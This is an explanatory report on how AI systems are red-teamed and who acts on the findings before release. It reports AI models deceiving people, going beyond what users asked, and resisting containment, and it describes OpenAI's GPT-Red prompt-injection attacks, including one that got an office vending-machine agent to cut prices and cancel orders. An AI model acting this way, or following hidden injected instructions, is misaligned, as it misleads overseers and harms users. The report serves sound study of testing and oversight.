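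The comparison doesn't show that people are better than machines at breaking models, because the private firms combined human experts with automated methods and the card doesn't explain how the institute worked. The firms and the institute also saw more of the safeguards than real attackers would, and OpenAI changed the system between rounds.

The institute may have chosen an area where OpenAI's monitoring was weaker. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring caught 94.8% of harmful biological cases but only 80.6% of harmful cybersecurity cases. Employees and outside-domain specialists had checked those examples, which is one of the few jobs the card clearly attributes to staff.

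The card also doesn't establish that employees missed what the institute found. It attributes the 10% result to an "internal red-teaming campaign", but that passage is about automated search. Employees may have found some of the same jailbreaks earlier, or none of them. OpenAI could settle this in future by publishing who made each serious finding first and roughly how long they took.

### GPT-Red and other automated attackers

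Six days after the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI described a model it had trained specifically to attack other models. According to *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again, much as a person would. It specialises in prompt injections, such as instructions hidden in an email.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which GPT-Red attacks several defending models and both sides improve by competing. In each scenario, the organisers specify what GPT-Red controls, such as part of a web page, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure. A defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it can't earn the reward by simply refusing to act. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

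OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on scenarios it had not trained on. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and the human red teamers in 13%. OpenAI doesn't say who employed the people, how many there were, how long they worked or how many attempts each side made. The number of attempts matters because even a weak attacker will break many scenarios with enough tries. Still, a company that wants to know whether hidden instructions can take over its agent probably cares more about the 84% success rate than about how many attempts it took.

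GPT-Red also worked against a real product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order another item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. An employee might have thought of any of these goals, but would have had less patience for practising the attacks.

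OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 1,400 for an even chance of at least one success. But GPT-Red supplied attacks for both the training and the test, so the result may overstate how well Sol resists other attacks. On a separate set of known attacks involving search and other tools, OpenAI gives Sol a robustness score of 0.910 out of 1. The two tests cover different attacks, so a low failure rate on one doesn't imply a low failure rate on the other.

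Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) explained in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier automated methods could usually produce varied attacks or effective ones, but rarely both. That criticism is now out of date for prompt injection. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack that imitates the target's reasoning. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

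GPT-Red is rewarded for causing failures that people have defined beforehand, so it is trained to find new routes to a listed harm, not to notice harms that nobody listed. An attacker trained to extract forbidden text from GPT-4o, for example, would not have been rewarded for noticing that the model was answering in the user's voice. Models can help add to the list. In 2024 OpenAI had one brainstorm requests for illicit advice, but people had already chosen that category. Today's models might be able to suggest categories too, but the GPT-Red experiments didn't test this.

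Automated testing also has trouble catching errors in professional advice. Suppose the invented assistant gives the wrong notice period for dismissing an employee in India. An Indian employment lawyer would spot the error on first reading. But if the answer is graded by a model trained on similar text, with the same gap in its training data, that model will mark it correct every time, and running the test 10,000 times will only make the result look more reliable.

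Machines are most useful once someone has found the problem. After outside red teamers exposed gaps in DALL-E 3's safeguards, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on theirs and turned them into a repeatable test, as Ahmad and colleagues describe. OpenAI added new rounds of automated attack to its regression tests of GPT-6 Astra. Employees would find it tedious to repeat hundreds of old attacks after every update, and they would make mistakes as they tired.

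### Why employees can't replace novices

Some of the most serious threat models concern an untrained person whom a model helps to do something dangerous. Testing this requires people without the relevant training. The quantity of interest, called uplift, is the difference between how well such people do with the model and how well they do with ordinary public tools:

uplift = average score with the model − average score without it

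Uplift is people's score on a task with the model minus their score without it, and employees can distort either score. In an invented example, novices score 2 out of 10 without the model and 5 with it, an uplift of 3. Professional chemists score 8 and 8.5, an uplift of only 0.5, which would make the model look much safer. Engineers who know no chemistry but are very good at using chatbots might go from 2 to 6, an uplift of 4, which would make it look more dangerous. Telling either group to "act like a novice" won't help much, because people can't reliably forget what they know.

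Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe an unusually large study of this kind in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Amazon ran the study on an unreleased model with help from an outside firm. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. After checking everyone's education and experience by hand, they had 527 usable "red teams", which seem to have been single participants.

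For three of the four fields, participants needed at least one relevant university-level course but could not have a degree in the subject. The nuclear part had no minimum. Most participants were therefore beginners with some background. These limits would exclude most of the employees a company would normally choose for such a test, including biologists, who know too much, and, outside the nuclear part, lawyers who never took a science course.

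The organisers divided the participants into three groups. One wrote a plan using only internet search, and another used the model from the start. The third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This design separated the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. The organisers also tried to balance the groups by experience with language models, since a group of skilled users could make the model seem more helpful than it was.

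Experts scored each plan without knowing whether the model had helped. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically reliable and equal at least 10% of the scoring scale. The study found material uplift only in the radiological field. Amazon then changed the model and its filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that results in follow-up tests no longer exceeded the thresholds. The participants wrote plans but didn't carry them out, so even this study relies on experts' estimates of what would have worked.

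About 7.5% of the people invited became usable participants. At that rate, a company that invited all 400 of its employees would get 30 participants, while the Amazon study averaged about 130 per field. Employees can still help by trying out the instructions and checking that the control group can't reach the model.

Asking experts is much cheaper. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had specialists try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much the model would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. The specialists could spot a missing step or a useless summary, but they were predicting how a novice would do, and a novice might misunderstand an instruction that seems clear to an expert.

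### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but sit inside a developer, with some of the access its employees have. They can follow a model through training and question the staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) suggests they can find blind spots and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Accenture's work at Anthropic will include red teaming and tests of safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

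In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to be accountable without publishing information that could help attackers or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and says they should own no shares in the company.

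According to Dmytro Sizov's article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), the team has six members, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

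The evaluators had less freedom under the earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto creates doubt, though, because the public never sees the reviews that a company blocks.

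The new access has already led to a disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An employee might have reached the same view, but would have found it much harder to publish.

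Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning, however. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR was still free to share its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on redacted material, which is far better than publishing nothing.

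OpenAI began its own programme of embedded assessments in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A year earlier, OpenAI's contracts required assessors to get written approval before publishing.

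Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site project to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for a higher score. This addresses the blind-spot problem quite directly, since outsiders will examine the tests that insiders chose.

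OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise. A fixed scope makes it easier to finish a project in six weeks, but it also lets the company decide what goes unexamined, so the assessors' right to describe those limits is important.

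Embedded evaluators may pick up the assumptions of the employees they work with. Rotating them would reduce this risk, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works. Most embedded evaluations also examine training, monitoring and the company's own risk assessments, so they don't replace a lawyer or support agent who tries the product as a customer would.

### Which tester for which question

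| Question | Most suitable tester |
|---|---|
| What is wrong with an early checkpoint, and which component is responsible? | Employees who know the system |
| Does an old jailbreak work again after an update? | An automated regression test |
| Can hidden instructions take over an agent? | An automated attacker, with people to set the scenarios |
| What harms are missing from the list? | Employees from varied jobs first, then outsiders with different backgrounds |
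| Is this legal or medical answer dangerously wrong? | A domain expert in that field, from inside or outside |
| How does the model treat a child or someone in crisis? | Clinicians and child-safety specialists, plus replayed conversations where users have consented |
| Does the model help an untrained person do something dangerous? | Novices from outside, with a control group and expert graders |
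| Can a skilled attacker still get past the safeguards? | Outside specialists, including government institutes |
| Is the company's own account of the risks accurate? | Embedded evaluators with the right to publish |

The invented company can't afford all of these. It could run an automated attacker against the email assistant overnight, have support agents test it during the day and pay an Indian employment lawyer for an afternoon.

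## Who acts on the findings before release

A recorded finding doesn't stop a launch by itself. Ten days before the invented company plans to release its email assistant, a security engineer hides an instruction in an email that gets the assistant to forward the customer list. The attack works in six of 20 attempts, and a reviewer confirms it the same afternoon. The engineer can't change the product and the reviewer can't move the launch date, so the report has to reach people who can.

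### From the tester to the release decision

Making one person responsible for the repair is safer than sending the report to three teams, because each team may wait for the other two. The fault might lie in the licensed model, in the security team's filter or in the software that passes emails to the model. Here, the lead engineer for the email feature stays responsible until the repair passes its retest, even if other people write the code.

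The company should also decide before testing begins which findings will stop the launch, because people who are ten days from a launch have good reason to see a fault as minor. Its rule might look like this:

| Severity | Example | Effect on the launch | Who may accept the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A hidden instruction makes the assistant send out customer records | Stops it, unless the company removes the feature | The chief executive and the board, after a successful retest |
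| High | Wrong advice about dismissing an employee in India | Stops it in India | The chief executive, with written legal advice |
| Moderate | A draft reply gives the wrong day | None, but the repair has a deadline | The head of product |
| Low | A clumsy but harmless phrase in Hindi | None | The lead engineer |

The last column is necessary because a repair rarely removes all of the risk. Even if the repaired assistant resists the attack 300 times in a row, as many as 1% of attacks could still succeed. If customers received 1,000 such emails a month, about ten could succeed each month. The chief executive and the board might accept this risk once the assistant has to ask the owner before it forwards anything. The head of product should not be able to accept it alone, because she has promised a launch date.

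Any tester could be allowed to put a launch on hold for one working day, which would be better than letting any tester cancel it. Only the person responsible for the release decision could lift the hold, and they would have to give written reasons. Letting every tester cancel a launch would go too far, because if 50 testers each had a 2% chance of doing so by mistake, at least one mistaken cancellation would be more likely than not.

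The security engineer should get a written answer too, explaining what the company decided, who decided it and how she can object. She may be the only person who can see that the repair blocks her exact wording and leaves the weakness in place.

### Who can stop a launch

According to some accounts, Microsoft's red team can block a launch directly, which would be unusual, since testers more often report to someone else who decides. In September 2024, OpenAI said that a safety committee of its board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Anthropic explains in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that specialists write up their findings about a model, other staff comment on them, and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer then makes the final judgement about how the model changes the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. A lawyer or support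 agent who joins a single exercise has no veto under any of these arrangements.

A judgement about risk is also different from a decision to release. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low with Mythos Preview, and its scaling policy did not require it to hold the model back. It still withheld the model from general release, largely because of the model's hacking skills. Another company could use the same discretion to release a model that worried its testers, as Google apparently did when it overruled a risk evaluation of Bard.

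Developers have promised to limit this discretion. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models and set risk thresholds. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* noted that the pledge could lead them to abandon models they couldn't make safe. It also quoted experts who wanted stronger legislation because promises alone were not enough.

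### What testers in China described

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did closely related work. Eight worked inside technology companies, including the first two, whose interviews were a pilot. Five were university researchers, two worked for firms that sell testing and two worked on government projects. The 15 main interviews averaged 46 minutes. Ren, Cheon and Li sorted what they heard into three organisational problems.

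The first problem is organisational resistance, in which people oppose or delay the changes that a serious finding requires. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a repair may mean redoing months of work.

One tester from an outside firm said his team had produced false disaster warnings in an AI weather product and paused its sensors. Managers at first thought the fake warnings might work as publicity on social media, but later furiously ordered the testers to stop. The engineers defending the system had no way to repair the flaw. Another outsourced tester recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of testing, that the defenders ought to win.

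In a milder example, an employee described testing an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually. Its first results fell short of the standard for Apple's App Store, which put a lot of pressure on the team. Colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

Organisational inertia means that red teamers find little because their working practices discourage a thorough search. A university researcher thought that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines. An outside expert remembered a manager telling testers to avoid any attack already described online, since the engineers would have fixed the fault behind it. Repaired faults can return, so that is a poor reason to skip an old attack.

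Ren and colleagues use the term "organisational mediocracy" for a company repairing only the worst faults, often to satisfy a regulator. An employee of a social media platform checked whether its chatbot used banned keywords. His four-person team divided the list of keywords among its members and discussed nothing beyond it. An employee of an e-commerce company said her employer would not be the least compliant in the industry but would "aim to be the second least".

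The testers were often in a weak position to object. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. The e-commerce employee also described managers gradually moving all testing for AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

These interviews are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they can't show how often it does. Ren and colleagues recruited people through social networks and asked them to suggest others, so participants may share employers and complaints. Only two of the 17 were women, and more than half had less than a year of red teaming experience. The keyword lists also reflect Chinese regulation.

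The evidence about employees is weaker than the overall findings suggest. Both reports of bosses suppressing results came from outsourced testers, whose firms depend on clients. Neither complaint about unimaginative attacks came from someone employed by a technology company. The employees mostly described pressure and minimal compliance, which is still worrying but is a different problem from being ordered to stop testing.

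### Red teaming for show

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether red teaming is security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safe without protecting them much. They compared six published exercises, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4 and the 2023 contest at DEF CON. Every exercise found problems with a model, but none led to a decision not to release it.

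The six exercises are a poor sample for judging whether findings ever stop a launch. Companies usually publish their safety testing when they release a model, so a model that failed its tests and never came out would be unlikely to appear. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do effective work in private, but they criticise the use of vaguely defined red teaming as an answer to every safety concern.

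The reviewers also found that outsiders often couldn't tell whether developers had fixed the problems. Only half of the exercises came with public examples of harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its cost. In a separate case, outside researchers told OpenAI about a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data. OpenAI changed the product only after the researchers published their paper 90 days later. The reviewers warn that without clear repairs and reports, red teaming could become "an approval-stamping process".

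Employees may find it particularly hard to prevent this. The reviewers point out that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because doing so would go against its interests, while outsiders may recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. They suggest teams of both employees and outsiders, provided the company has to disclose what the team recommended and how the company responded.

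At a minimum, Feffer and colleagues want reports to include:

- the resources the exercise used;
- whether it succeeded by goals that the organisers set beforehand;
- the repairs that followed from its findings;
- any other relevant tests of the same system.

Salesforce's account of its xGen hackathon would not meet the first two points because it omits the hours and the success rates. Companies could also name whoever accepted the remaining risk, or give that person's position. This would take almost no effort and would not help an attacker.

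Two years after the review, OpenAI did cancel a release. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It also tended to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back.

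This is good evidence that test results can stop a launch at a large developer, even when it is only weeks away. It does not show that an employee exercise did so, because Jain's explanation concerned tests of the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview also followed from tests of what the model could do. The company has not credited staff from other departments with the decisive finding in either case.

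Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with taking its responsibilities seriously but argues that a private company should not make such decisions alone. He has a point, because nobody outside OpenAI could have required it to scrap Astra 6.1 if its executives had decided the results were good enough.

### What staff believe and what tests show

If a red teamer reports that "this model leaked the customer list in six of 20 attempts", another person can repeat the test and may get a different result. A report that "this model is unsafe" may rest on years of experience, but nobody can check it until someone explains what the model would do, under what conditions and how often.

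Anthropic, for example, used opinion as evidence when it surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements to the software around it. The question was about the model's ability to do research, so the answers do not show how many respondents thought it was safe to release.

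With only eighteen answers, even if the respondents were a random sample, the share of all staff who agreed with the one positive answer could be anywhere from less than 1% to 27%. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the respondents, as happened with its previous model. Such discussions can clear up misunderstandings, but if a company questions only the people who gave the alarming answer, the number cannot rise.

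Anthropic had good reason to ask employees, because the model had passed the company's human performance thresholds on nearly all of its automated research tasks, and those tests could no longer show that it fell short. The Responsible Scaling Officer therefore relied partly on conversations with employees to judge that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. However, in the first weeks of use, employees credited the model with several major research contributions, and when the company followed up, these proved smaller or different from what people had first thought.

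That November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

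The sources were anonymous, and Mills did not say what share of employees "many" represents. People who are alarmed are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The article gives no model version, task or failure rate that an outsider could check. But the sources may have seen test results that the companies have not published, so it would be a mistake to dismiss their views as anxiety.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It pointed out that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither reply contradicts the employees' central claim. Anthropic makes a fair point that cancelling a launch doesn't end the danger, since staff may go on using the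 model every day.

A company can make an employee's worry about a model more useful by asking for a testable prediction. Someone who thinks the model hides its reasoning might predict that it will conceal a forbidden shortcut in at least one of 200 tasks. If it doesn't, the employee can explain why the test missed the problem or become less worried. The company should also record the original concern, because the right test may not exist yet.

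### When employees disagree

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reported both sides for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out but gave no details.

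The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He added that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

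Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to warn an evaluator, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety, none of which is in Chan's report.

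The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the breach. An employee red teamer who finds a serious flaw doesn't know the details of the case and may decide it is safer to tell nobody outside the team.

### What the law requires and protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates how developers handle the most severe risks. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, including the risk from using models internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how involved outside evaluators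 were.

The law lets companies choose their testing methods, so it doesn't require an exercise with employees. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The invented company is too small for the law's duties to apply, and its leak of customer records would fall well below that threshold.

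SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who report certain concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's safety rules. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

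The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would probably qualify, but a communications officer who spends an afternoon on red teaming might not. The law also doesn't include outside evaluators or journalists among the people to whom employees can safely report, so talking to METR would not by itself be protected, although a letter to an internal body with the power to investigate might be.

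An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in general, but only when they report something they reasonably believe is illegal. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. A tester at such a company might therefore have better protection for reporting that executives misled investors about a model's safety than for reporting that the model was unsafe.

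Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. Providers can use employees, outsiders or machines for the testing. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models agree to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, to assign responsibility for managing those risks, and not to retaliate against workers who report them to the authorities. The Act also extends the EU's whistleblower directive to cover reports of breaches of the Act.

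Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had also agreed, under the White House accord of September 2026, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, and a company could meet the deadline with a safety team that has no power to stop a launch. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check.
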